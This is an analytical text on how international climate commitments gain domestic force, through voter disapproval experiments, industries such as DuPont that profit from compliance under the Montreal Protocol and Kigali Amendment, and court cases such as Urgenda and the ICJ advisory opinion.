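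Other kinds of outside judgement may work even less well. Asif Efrat and Omer Yair (2023) found evidence of dismissal and backlash in public reactions to international rankings. In the Paris experiments, the critics were mainly asking the government to do more of something most participants already wanted. Criticism of a popular violation, such as harsh treatment of terrorism suspects, is a harder test.

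### From disapproval to votes

A voter can disapprove of a broken pledge and still vote for the government because of its tax policy. In *Do Pledges Bind?*, Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) therefore asked 2,013 Americans to choose between hypothetical presidential candidates. Each person saw ten pairs of candidates who differed at random on twelve characteristics, including party, age, healthcare policy and taxes. Some candidates promised to meet the country's Paris pledge, and others said they would not meet it because they wanted to keep fossil fuel energy cheap.

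Rejecting the pledge reduced a candidate's share of the vote by 6 percentage points on average. The only position that reduced it more was offering tax cuts just to people on high incomes. The penalty for rejecting the pledge came almost entirely from Democrats, among whom it was 13 points. Republicans slightly preferred candidates who rejected it.

Party loyalty limited the penalty for rejecting the pledge in a general election. When one candidate came from each party, Democrats chose their own party's candidate 67 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of the time if that candidate rejected the pledge. The penalty was larger in Democratic primaries, where rejecting the pledge reduced a candidate's support by 14 points. Democratic voters can therefore discipline Democratic politicians, but they have much less influence over a Republican president, who can win without most of their votes.

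The candidates who rejected the pledge also opposed the emissions cuts, so some of the votes they lost reflect the policy rather than the broken promise. The second experiment in *Do Pledges Bind?*, in which 1,232 people read about a president who had inherited a pledge, has the same limitation. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval was about 0.45 lower when independent monitors said his policies would prevent the country from meeting the pledge. Approval fell further, from 0.305 to 0.251, if other big emitters were keeping their own promises. This modest difference suggests that some voters object more to a broken commitment when other countries are keeping theirs.

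A third experiment, with about 2,000 people, tried to hold the policy constant. Everyone read about a president who supported electric vehicles and renewable energy after the United States had promised to halve its emissions. Half also read that independent monitors thought his policies made the country much more likely to reach its goal. This information raised approval by only 0.037, from 0.546 to 0.583. Some of that increase may have come from learning that the policies work, rather than from a desire to reward the president for keeping a promise.

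The gap between 0.45 and 0.037 is probably the paper's most useful result. It suggests that much of the apparent anger at broken climate pledges is anger at weak climate policy, although the two experiments are not exactly comparable, since one president was breaking the pledge and the other was merely not known to be keeping it.

### What voters hear outside a survey

Participants in these experiments learn about the violation from the researcher. Tingley and Tomz based their main results on people who answered at least 80 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly, although including the others did not change their conclusions. They describe their estimates as the potential effects of criticism on people who hear about it. If only one voter in five heard it, a 22-point fall in approval would average 4.4 points across the electorate (0.2 × 22). Tingley and Tomz add that the effects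 might have been smaller if they had measured approval of particular politicians, which depends on much besides climate policy.

Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press, because without one the public cannot reliably learn that a leader has failed. Even with a free press, people may be misinformed. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, models citizens who learn about a policy partly from politicians with reasons to mislead them and partly from media that make mistakes and may be biased. The opposition has an incentive to claim that a promise was broken whether or not it was.

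Casler and colleagues argue that climate targets make this easier because a country is either on track or not. They examined about 95,000 fifteen-second extracts from television news about climate change and found that those mentioning Paris were 10 percentage points more likely to use words such as "meet", "fail" or "target". This is weak evidence that viewers understood the issue better, because the list of words also included "pledge" and "commit", which reporters could hardly avoid when describing an agreement made up of pledges.

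Leaders can also frame their promises so that they never clearly break them. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) found that audience costs seldom mattered much in the international crises they examined. Leaders tended to avoid unambiguous threats, and the public cared more about the policy than about whether it matched what the leader had said. A climate minister can likewise choose a vague target or a distant deadline. If the breach is clear, the government can still blame a recession or new information. Research by Julia Morse and Tyler Pratt suggests that leaders can reduce public disapproval by reframing a violation of international law.

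The United States' withdrawals from the Paris Agreement show how hard it is to detect a penalty for broken commitments in real elections. After Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, 55 per cent of Americans in one survey thought it had hurt the country's leadership in the world. He lost the 2020 election, but won in 2024 after promising to leave again. Neither result isolates the effect of the withdrawal, because voters were also judging the pandemic in 2020 and inflation in 2024. Trump had also campaigned against the agreement before he first took office, so breaking President Obama's commitment to other countries fulfilled a promise to his own voters.

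## Industries that profit from compliance

Many voters never hear that their government has broken an international commitment, and those who do may care more about taxes. A company that loses sales because of the breach will notice quickly and have good reason to complain. Some firms are therefore stronger compliance constituencies than citizens' groups, but they usually defend only the parts of a commitment that make them money.

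### Why firms can be stronger enforcers than citizens

Suppose keeping a treaty is worth $300 million a year to 100 million consumers and $200 million to four manufacturers. The consumers gain more in total, but each gains only $3, which is hardly worth the effort of writing to a legislator. Each manufacturer gains $50 million and can pay for lawyers and lobbyists. Governments also depend on firms for technical knowledge, since a chemical company knows better than any ministry how soon it can replace a product.

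Industry groups also tend to last. In 1980, American makers and users of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist regulation. The same group, under a slightly different name, was lobbying for a climate treaty four decades later.

A firm can profit from compliance in three ways. It may sell what the rule requires, as the maker of a cleaner refrigerant does. It may have already paid the cost of compliance and want its rivals to pay it too. Or it may have no stake in the rule itself but fear that foreign governments will retaliate against its exports if its own government breaks the rule.

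Firms that benefit from compliance want different things. A firm that sells the required product gains from a stricter rule. A firm that has paid to comply wants its rivals to face the same rule, but it might be just as happy if the government repealed the rule for everyone. An exporter cares about compliance only while the threat of retaliation lasts.

### DuPont's change of position

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, which were used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and aerosol sprays. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, the company promised to stop making them if credible research showed a serious threat. It also urged Congress to wait two or three years for better evidence.

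American consumers and regulators turned against CFC sprays. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) describes how this left American factories with spare capacity and kept CFC prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. European producers went on selling CFCs for aerosols, and American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. DuPont had thus experienced a national rule that its foreign rivals did not face.

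In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on uses of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) other than in aerosols, but the Reagan administration had little interest in them. DuPont stopped its research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for a new chemical while they could still buy CFCs.

British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, also sued the EPA and won a settlement requiring it to decide on domestic CFC limits, according to the group's *Clean Air Warrior*. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began reviewing the evidence and concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. One of them and the director of the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. That September DuPont announced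 that it supported an international limit on the growth of CFC emissions, which broke the industry's united opposition, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005).

An international limit would bind DuPont's European rivals and create a market for CFC substitutes, which the company expected to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs. If it sold only 40 per cent as much by volume at five times the price, its revenue would double (0.4 × 5 = 2). Few competitors could afford to develop the new chemicals. Customers would not resist much, because the refrigerant was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith 1998) dates the expiry of DuPont's CFC patents to the 1940s, which contradicts the popular story that the company changed sides because those patents were running out.

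DuPont did not yet want a ban on CFCs when governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. A company spokeswoman said at the time that cutbacks were unnecessary and that substitutes were five to seven years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. DuPont still backed the treaty's 50 per cent cut because it expected American law to be stricter without a treaty.

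In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman said the company did not intend to stop making CFCs. An international scientific panel then reported that ozone was already thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and three weeks after the chairman's statement DuPont called for a complete phase-out. Three senators had also reminded DuPont of its old promise, although the company denied that their letter made a difference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

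A DuPont official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had already settled the commercial question in 1986, when it moved towards substitutes. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes a DuPont manager as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

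### The protocol's trade restrictions

A limit on CFCs would have helped DuPont much less if producers could move to a country outside the treaty and export from there. The original text of UNEP's *Article 4* closed this gap in stages. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They then had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those too, unless they objected to the list. They also had to consider banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, which could have included electronics.

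The Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members gave manufacturers in those countries a reason to want their governments to join, even if the manufacturers had nothing to gain from the chemicals themselves. The restrictions also protected firms that had invested in substitutes. When smugglers brought cheap CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, the legal producers pressed the authorities to stop the smuggling. Their pressure is a clearer case of enforcement than DuPont's earlier lobbying over the treaty's terms.

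By 1991 the parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000. That year DuPont executives urged the EPA to go faster, and President George H. W. Bush later moved the American deadline to the end of 1995. The protocol has since halted 99 per cent of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

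### Whether the treaty created its supporters

If DuPont already had substitutes and wanted to sell them, the treaty may have ratified a change already under way. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues roughly this. DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the leading substitute, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. Public pressure was also modest. A poll taken around the turn of 1988 ranked ozone depletion fourteenth among 28 environmental problems. But the article acknowledges that regulation and technology depended on each other, quoting the political scientist Karen Litfin's remark that "without regulation there could be no substitutes".

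*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) uses patents and scientific articles to test whether the Montreal Protocol encouraged work on substitutes for CFCs. It compares mentions of 14 possible substitutes with mentions of air pollutants that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. Work on the substitutes was rare and flat before the treaty was signed in 1987. Relative to the comparison group, the treaty was associated with a 400 per cent increase in patents and a 500 per cent increase in articles. A second method, which builds a closer comparison from a weighted mix of the other chemicals, gave smaller increases of about 135 and 180 per cent.

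Patents rose gradually after governments signed the treaty. Dugoua argues that they would have jumped immediately if firms had made their discoveries earlier and kept them secret until the treaty created a market. Chemists had known the molecules for decades, but companies lacked a cheap way to make them in bulk, evidence that they were safe and equipment that could use them.

Dugoua's study makes it hard to believe that firms had already developed substitutes. It is less conclusive about the treaty's effect, because patents rose significantly only from 1989, after the alarming scientific findings of March 1988 and DuPont's announcement. The comparison group accounts for general growth in chemical research but not for news about ozone. Dugoua found a similar increase for substitutes that consumers never encountered, which counts against consumer pressure as the cause, but the science may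 have led firms to expect stricter regulation with or without the treaty.

DuPont began supporting international limits on CFCs a year before the Montreal Protocol, in large part because of the threat of American regulation, but the treaty probably increased that support. DuPont spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, according to Falkner, and it needed governments to keep restricting CFCs to recover the money. This qualifies the view of Downs and colleagues that the protocol was shallow, since a modest first agreement can give firms a reason to support a deeper one.

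### The Kigali Amendment

Many of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs by more than 80 per cent over about 30 years. American companies, including Honeywell and Chemours, DuPont's former chemicals business, had already developed replacements.

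Congress acted on HFCs before the Senate voted on the amendment. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of December 2020 required the EPA to cut HFC production and imports by 85 per cent within about 15 years. Its sponsors included Tom Carper, a Democrat from Delaware, where Chemours has its headquarters, and John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, where Honeywell then made one of the new refrigerants.

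Business groups then lobbied for ratification, mainly to protect exports. The current text of Article 4 bans trade in HFCs with countries that have not accepted the limits, and HRAI's *US Senate Ratifies Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol* notes that the United States would have faced restrictions in the 2030s. IIR's *US Senate votes to ratify the Kigali Amendment* reports the industry's estimate that ratification would support 33,000 manufacturing jobs and bring in $12.5 billion of investment, though the industry wanted the treaty and so had an incentive to overstate these benefits.

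The Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27 on 21 September 2022 (Benshoff 2022, *The U.S. ratifies treaty to phase down HFCs*). With 21 Republicans in favour, it cleared the required two-thirds of senators voting by five votes. A month earlier, every Republican senator had opposed the Inflation Reduction Act, a much larger climate law. Georgetown Law's *The Kigali Amendment* credits business support with making Republican votes easier to win. In his office's statement on the vote, Kennedy emphasised exports and competition with China.

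Ratification probably did little to reduce American emissions, because the AIM Act already required the cuts. The 2016 agreement may have had more influence, since it showed companies what foreign markets would soon require and gave Congress a target.

The alliance behind the cuts came under strain in 2026. In May the EPA loosened its rules on which refrigerants new equipment could use. After supermarkets complained about costs, the agency gave them until 2032 to meet the original standards for new systems. It expected the changes to save $976 million, mostly for supermarkets, according to Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Changes To "Technology Transitions" Provisions Of The AIM Act* (2026). Makers of semiconductor equipment also won a delay after suing.

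In June, HARDI (2026), an association of refrigeration distributors, joined two contractors' associations in challenging the supermarket delay. They argued that it would increase demand for HFCs while the AIM Act was reducing supply, and cited the EPA's own forecast that refrigerant prices would rise by 12 to 24 per cent by 2029. But they welcomed another part of the rule, which let them install older home air conditioners they still had in stock. Nineteen state attorneys general and the NRDC filed their own lawsuits in July (Gray, 2026, *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback*).

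### Exporters and trade rulings

Exporters may defend a trade rule they would otherwise ignore when their government's violation of it puts their sales at risk. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The World Trade Organization ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American goods, including Florida oranges. Bush lifted the tariffs less than a month after the ruling. However, exporters were not the only group pressing him to comply, since American manufacturers that bought steel had opposed the tariffs from the start.

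A dispute over meat labels shows the exporters' role more clearly. The United States required shops to label beef and pork with where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered, which discouraged American firms from buying Canadian and Mexican livestock. Canada and Mexico won a case against the rule, and in December 2015 arbitrators set the permitted retaliation at about $1 billion a year. American food companies and other exporters had formed a coalition to press for repeal, and Congress repealed the rule for beef and pork that month.

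Exporters threatened with retaliation need only for the threat to end, and a government can sometimes pay to end it without complying. After Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies, the United States agreed in 2010 to pay Brazil's cotton industry $147 million a year to hold off retaliation while the subsidies continued. Exporters also have less reason to fear retaliation now that governments that lose trade cases can stall the rulings.

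### Firms bound by anti-bribery law

The United States made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials in 1977. The companies complained that they were losing contracts to foreign rivals, some of which could deduct bribes from their taxes. In 1988 Congress told the president to seek an agreement with other industrial countries, and in 1997 they signed the Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which requires members to prohibit such bribes.

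Many parties to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention passed laws against foreign bribery but prosecuted few cases. American prosecutors could help American firms by pursuing foreign rivals that had some connection to the United States. In 2008 the German company Siemens paid about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities to settle bribery cases. Sarah Kaczmarek and Abraham Newman found in 2011 that countries were much more likely to enforce their own bribery laws after American authorities had taken action against their companies.

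The complaint that rivals escape a rule can also be used to argue for weakening it. In February 2025 President Trump paused new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the 1977 law against bribing foreign officials, arguing that it put American companies at a disadvantage. Guidelines issued that June allowed enforcement to resume but directed prosecutors to consider whether a bribe had caused an American company to lose business. The policy could keep pressure on foreign competitors while easing it on American firms.

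### Opponents, incumbents and changing markets

Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that climate policy would not repeat the success of the ozone treaty, because its costs would fall heavily on a few industries while its benefits would be widely spread. DuPont could replace CFCs with another of its own products, but a coal company cannot use its mine to produce clean energy. Oil, coal and car companies campaigned through the Global Climate Coalition against the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set emissions limits for rich countries. That July the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, and the United States never ratified the protocol. These industries are a powerful opposing constituency, with the same advantages of money and organisation as the firms that backed Kigali.

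Companies that support a rule may also shape it to suit their own products, and a firm that profits from replacing one harmful chemical can become an obstacle to replacing the next. After 1987 DuPont invested heavily in HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do, while its British rival ICI moved faster towards HFCs. Falkner describes government positions then diverging in the same way, with most European countries pressing for an earlier end to HCFCs than the United States wanted. In 1990 DuPont argued against limits on HCFCs in Congress. Years later Chemours asked the EPA for help in competing with natural refrigerants, according to The Intercept (2018).

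A change in the market can also end a company's support. In 2020 BP said it would cut its oil and gas production by 40 per cent by 2030. It reduced the target to 25 per cent in 2023, after energy prices soared, and dropped it in 2025 under pressure from investors who wanted higher returns.

### Clean-energy firms since 2025

The Inflation Reduction Act was supposed to create an industry strong enough to defend climate policy. It offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and factories, and much of the new manufacturing investment went to Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans urged their party in a letter to preserve energy tax credits.

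Nearly all of these Republican legislators voted in July 2025 for a law that sharply cut the clean-energy tax credits. Buyers of electric cars lost theirs at the end of September 2025. To qualify, wind and solar projects had to start construction by 4 July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027. Senators did drop a proposed new tax on wind and solar projects, and they kept credits for batteries, nuclear and geothermal power into the 2030s. The firms had enough influence to protect parts of the policy, but the legislators cared more about passing their party's tax cuts.

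Companies had more success in court when they had already spent money on a project. In August 2025 the government stopped work on Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island that was about 80 per cent complete, and a judge let construction resume a month later. The government suspended five offshore wind projects that December, and by early February 2026 judges had let all five resume.

The developers based their cases on their permits and on American administrative law. They could make little use of the Paris Agreement, because it does not require a country to build wind farms or keep a tax credit. Refrigerant firms had a statute that set fixed limits on HFC supply, and those limits stayed in force even as the EPA loosened its rules on equipment.

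## How courts and legislatures give force to non-binding climate targets

Some litigants have successfully relied on non-binding international climate targets. They needed a legal hook, meaning a provision of domestic law that allows a court or regulator to act on an international commitment. Some found one in old and very general rules, such as the duty to protect life. In other countries, the legislature had supplied one by writing a climate target into a statute.

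### How a target can measure a duty

The argument that persuaded the Dutch courts has four steps:

1. Domestic law puts an open-ended duty on the government, for example to protect life or to act with reasonable care.
2. Scientists broadly agree on the danger and on roughly how much governments must do to avoid it.
3. Governments, including the one in court, have endorsed a target that matches this scientific view.
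4. The court uses the target to decide whether the government has met its duty.

Suppose the law requires landlords to take reasonable care of their tenants' safety but does not mention smoke alarms. Fire engineers agree that a house needs an alarm on every floor, and a landlords' association has recommended this for years. A landlord who voted for the recommendation fits only one alarm in a three-storey house. The recommendation is not law, but a judge can use it to decide what reasonable care means, and the landlord will struggle to explain why he ignored it.

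### The Urgenda case

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, wrote to the prime minister in November 2012 to ask for a 40 per cent cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2020, compared with 1990. The government refused, and Urgenda sued. In June 2015 the Hague District Court ordered a cut of at least 25 per cent. An appeal court upheld the order in 2018, and so did the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019).

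Urgenda had little trouble establishing standing, the legal right to bring a case, because Dutch law lets a foundation sue on behalf of the people whose interests it represents. The District Court based the open-ended duty on Dutch negligence law, while the higher courts based it on Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect life and private and family life. The Dutch constitution requires judges to apply the convention directly. The European Court of Human Rights had already held that governments must take suitable measures against a real and immediate risk to life that they know about, and the Dutch judges applied this rule to a danger that would develop over decades.

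The figure came from a 2007 scenario published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In this scenario for keeping warming below 2°C, developed countries would cut their emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020. Climate summits repeatedly endorsed this range up to 2015. The Supreme Court agreed with the government that the range was not binding, but held that non-binding agreements can help to define a human rights duty when they express a very widely supported view.

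The government argued that the range applied to developed countries as a group, and that European Union rules required less of it. The judges replied that the United Nations climate convention makes each state responsible for its own share, and that the government had not explained why a country with very high emissions per person should do less than the group.

The government also argued that it could catch up later, with cuts of 49 per cent by 2030 and 95 per cent by 2050. However, greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere, so a country that delays must later make steeper and more expensive cuts to have the same effect. The government conceded that a straight line through its later targets gave a cut of 28 per cent in 2020.

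The Dutch government's earlier statements further weakened its position. Until 2011 it had aimed for a 30 per cent cut, and in 2009 a minister had told parliament that 25 to 40 per cent was necessary to keep the 2°C goal credible. It then lowered its target to 20 per cent at the European level without showing that the smaller cut was safe. When the appeal court ruled in 2018, official forecasters expected a 23 per cent cut by 2020, with an uncertainty range of 19 to 27 per cent. The order therefore required only slightly more than the central forecast.

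The government's broadest objection was that elected politicians, not judges, should decide how fast to cut emissions. It added that Dutch courts may not order parliament to legislate. The Supreme Court accepted that government and parliament have wide discretion over climate policy, but held that courts must decide whether those bodies have stayed within the law, including human rights law. It also distinguished between ordering a result and ordering a particular statute. The government could make the 25 per cent cut by closing coal plants, taxing fuel or any other lawful means.

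The courts chose the bottom of the IPCC range because they considered anything above the minimum a matter for politicians. The Supreme Court added that judges could derive such a duty from non-binding agreements only in "clear-cut cases".

### Dutch emissions after the ruling

The Netherlands reported emissions of 164.3 million tonnes in 2020, 25.5 per cent below the 1990 level of 220.5 million. But *The Contribution of Urgenda to the Mitigation of Climate Change* (Mayer 2023) attributes most of the late decline to the pandemic and cheap gas. Total emissions dropped 9 per cent in a single year. Transport emissions fell 15 per cent as people travelled less, and emissions from energy industries fell 16 per cent, largely because power companies switched from coal to gas. When gas prices and economic activity rose in 2021, emissions climbed to about 167.8 million tonnes, only 23.9 per cent below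 1990.

The government took no measures to carry out the ruling until 2019, although the 2015 order had applied immediately. It then closed the Hemweg coal plant in Amsterdam five years early, put more money into renewable energy subsidies and taxed imported waste. Mayer estimates that together these measures reduced Dutch emissions in 2020 by 1.3 million tonnes, or 0.6 per cent of the 1990 level. Nearly all of the reduction came from closing Hemweg, whose emissions he assumes would otherwise have fallen by about half, as a similar plant's did.

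Without those 1.3 million tonnes, the Dutch cut would have been 24.9 per cent, just short of the target. That gap is too small to prove that the Netherlands met the target because of the ruling, since the emissions inventory has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

Mayer thinks the measures slightly increased global emissions, by a total of 0.3 million tonnes between 2020 and 2029. He assumes that imported electricity replaced the output of the coal plant, and that the tax sent British rubbish to landfill instead of Dutch incinerators. Because the figure is so small, it depends heavily on these assumptions. The finding that the measures did little by 2020 is much firmer, since the government started so late.

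Mayer's calculation covers only what the government did specifically to comply. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* says the case also increased pressure to adopt the 2019 Climate Act, which set the 49 per cent target for 2030, although the government was already preparing the law. The government also linked the case to a cap on coal plants' emissions that began in 2022, but suspended the cap that June when Russia cut gas supplies. Mayer replies that the case may have hindered new climate policy as much as it helped, for example by reducing political support. Neither view is easy to test, because nobody knows what Dutch politicians would have done without the case.

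### Four other routes

Courts elsewhere have mostly avoided choosing a percentage themselves.

| Case | Legal hook | Main fault the court found | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neubauer* (Germany, 2021) | Constitutional freedoms and duty to protect the environment | Too little detail on cuts after 2030 | Set targets from 2031 by the end of 2022 |
| *Grande-Synthe* (France, 2021) | Statutory target of a 40 per cent cut by 2030 | Policies too weak to reach the target | Take all necessary measures by March 2022 |
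| South Korean climate case (2024) | Constitutional right to a healthy environment | No targets for 2031 to 2049 | Amend the law by February 2026 |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen* (Strasbourg, 2024) | European Convention on Human Rights, Article 8 | No quantified limit on national emissions, and a missed 2020 target | No specific measures |

In the case brought by young people in Germany, the court based its ruling on freedom. It found no breach of the duty to protect life and health up to 2030, as the Ecologic Institute explains. Germany's 2019 climate law required a 55 per cent cut in emissions by 2030. An official advisory council had estimated that from 2020 Germany could emit about 6.7 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and still do its part to limit warming to 1.75°C. The law would have allowed about 6 billion of those tonnes by 2030.

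The judges said that the law would "irreversibly offload major emission reduction burdens onto periods after 2030", as Clean Energy Wire (2021) reported. Almost everything people do causes some emissions, so the next generation would have had to give up a great deal very quickly. The judges could assess this against the Paris temperature goal because parliament had already written that goal into the climate law.

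The South Korean Constitutional Court found much the same gap. The country's law required a 40 per cent cut in emissions from 2018 levels by 2030 and carbon neutrality by 2050, but set no targets for the years between. The court left the 2030 target in place and told the legislature to set the missing ones. This approach requires less scientific agreement than *Urgenda* did, since judges can see that a target is missing without deciding how high it should be.

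Grande-Synthe, a low-lying town near Dunkirk, complained to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, that the government was doing too little about climate change. The court held that the Paris Agreement had no direct effect in French law but should guide how judges interpret French law. French law already contained the 40 per cent target, so the court only had to decide whether current policies would meet it.

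In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that heatwaves put them at particular risk. The European Court of Human Rights held that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people a right to effective protection from the serious effects of climate change. Governments have wide discretion over how to cut emissions, but they must set and follow a timetable and a quantified limit. The British judge, Tim Eicke, dissented because he thought the majority had created a right that the convention did not contain.

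The Strasbourg court let the association bring the case but rejected the claims of four individual members, who had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough. On the same day it dismissed a complaint by Damien Carême, the former mayor of Grande-Synthe, because he no longer lived there. Campaign organisations therefore have a better chance than individuals of bringing such cases in Strasbourg.

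### Framework statutes and climate councils

A legislature can turn a target into a statutory duty, which spares judges most of the work of giving it legal force. The United Kingdom's Climate Change Act 2008 requires a minister to ensure that net emissions in 2050 are at least a set percentage below the 1990 level. The figure was originally 80 per cent, and Parliament raised it to 100 per cent in 2019. Because 2050 is far beyond any minister's term, the Act also requires carbon budgets, which limit total emissions over five-year periods. Parliament approves each budget about twelve years ahead. The government must prepare policies to meet the budgets and explain those policies to Parliament.

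Campaigners can challenge a weak plan in court long before anyone misses a target. In July 2022 the High Court in London ruled the government's net zero strategy unlawful because the minister had approved it without knowing how much each policy would contribute. The cuts that officials had quantified added up to only 95 per cent of what the carbon budget for 2033 to 2037 required. In May 2024 the court rejected the replacement plan too, because the minister had wrongly assumed that every policy would work in full. A new government published a third plan in October 2025.

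In 2020, Ireland's Supreme Court struck down the national climate plan under a 2015 statute that required the plan to specify how the country would reach its goal for 2050. The court found the plan too vague for an interested reader to judge. The campaign group that brought the case won under the statute, although the court rejected its human rights arguments because the group, as a company, had no life or health of its own to protect.

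Many framework laws also create an independent climate council. Britain's Climate Change Committee recommends the level of each carbon budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress, and the government must reply. In May 2019 the committee advised that a net zero target would meet the country's obligations under the Paris Agreement, and Parliament adopted one the following month. Unlike the technical experts who review Paris reports, a council can say openly that a government's policies are inadequate.

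In Dai's terms, a council improves the information available to people who want the government to comply. A small campaign group cannot easily model a national energy system, but it can cite an official body that has. Judges also benefit from this information. The Conseil d'État relied on assessments by France's High Council on Climate, and the German court took its estimate of remaining emissions from an advisory council.

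Climate councils cannot make a government follow their advice, and a legislature can change the law that gives a target its force. In 2024 Germany stopped requiring individual ministries to take immediate action when their sectors exceeded annual limits. In October 2025 the leader of Britain's Conservative Party promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if she won power. A framework statute makes a target harder to abandon quietly, because the government has to ask the legislature to change the law, but it offers little protection against a majority that openly wants to abandon the target.

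### Why other cases failed

Campaigners against a third runway at Heathrow Airport tried and failed to hold the British government to the Paris Agreement in court. The law required the government to explain how its airport policy took account of "Government policy" on climate change. In February 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that this included the Paris Agreement, which Britain had ratified. The Supreme Court reversed the decision that December, holding that the phrase meant settled, published policy, which at the time was the target of cutting emissions 80 per cent by 2050. Neither ratification nor ministers' statements that Britain would need to go further had made the Paris goals part of that policy.

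The Supreme Court also found that the government had not ignored the Paris Agreement, because it had relied on the Climate Change Committee's advice that the existing target could stay in place for now. A council's advice can therefore help a government defend itself against a legal challenge as well as expose it to one. The runway still needed planning permission, which would depend on the climate targets in force when that decision was made.

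In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people claimed in 2015 that federal support for fossil fuels violated their constitutional rights. A federal appeals court accepted in 2020 that climate change was harming some of them and that federal policy had contributed, but dismissed the case by two votes to one. The majority thought no American court had the power to order what the plaintiffs wanted, a court-supervised plan to phase out fossil fuels. The plaintiffs therefore lacked standing, because American law requires them to seek a remedy that the court can provide. The Supreme Court refused to revive the case in March 2025.

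The Dutch judges only had to set a percentage and a date for emissions cuts, which was much less than the *Juliana* plaintiffs asked of American judges. Those plaintiffs might still have lost if they had asked for the same thing, since American law had no equivalent of the European Convention on Human Rights and no accepted national percentage.

In *Pabai v Commonwealth of Australia*, Pabai Pabai and Paul Kabai sued the government for negligence. They live on low islands in the Torres Strait, between Australia and Papua New Guinea, where the sea floods homes and graves. In July 2025 the Federal Court found that the government had paid little real attention to the best available science when it set emissions targets in 2015, 2020 and 2021. But the court ruled against the two men because it held that the law of negligence does not impose a duty of care on decisions of high government policy,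 such as national targets.

The islanders also could not prove that a stricter Australian target would have prevented measurable damage to their homes, and Australian negligence law does not compensate people for the loss of their culture. The judge suggested that change would have to come through elections, in which a few thousand islanders have little influence in a country of 27 million people. The islanders have appealed.

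The Dutch government argued that its emissions were too small to matter. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that human rights law made each country responsible for its share. A claim for damages, by contrast, usually requires the claimant to prove that the defendant caused a particular loss, which is much harder when every country contributes to the harm.

Some cases fail because there is no agreed figure for how much a particular defendant should cut its emissions. In 2021 the Hague District Court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030, including those from the fuel it sells. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It accepted that Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions but found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which an individual oil company should do so.

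Courts can find it hard to decide how much a particular country should cut its emissions. Mayer argues in *The judicial assessment of states’ action on climate change mitigation* that judges have been looking for an "elusive benchmark", either by working down from a global goal or by comparing what states do. Courts still sometimes order specific cuts. In November 2023, a Brussels appeal court ordered Belgian authorities to cut emissions by 55 per cent by 2030.

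### The International Court of Justice's opinion

On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, issued an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, which gave litigants a new source of authority. Pacific Island students had started the campaign for it in 2019, and Vanuatu took their idea to the UN General Assembly. The opinion was unanimous but, like all the court's advisory opinions, is not binding.

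The International Court of Justice found that governments are not entirely free to choose their Paris targets, though they had often acted as if they were. Its president, reading out the opinion, said national plans must be of the highest possible ambition, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The plans must also become stricter over time and contribute adequately to the temperature goal, and governments must pursue measures capable of achieving them. Mondaq's *ICJ Climate Advisory Opinion* explains that the court treated 1.5°C as the primary goal for judging whether governments are doing enough.

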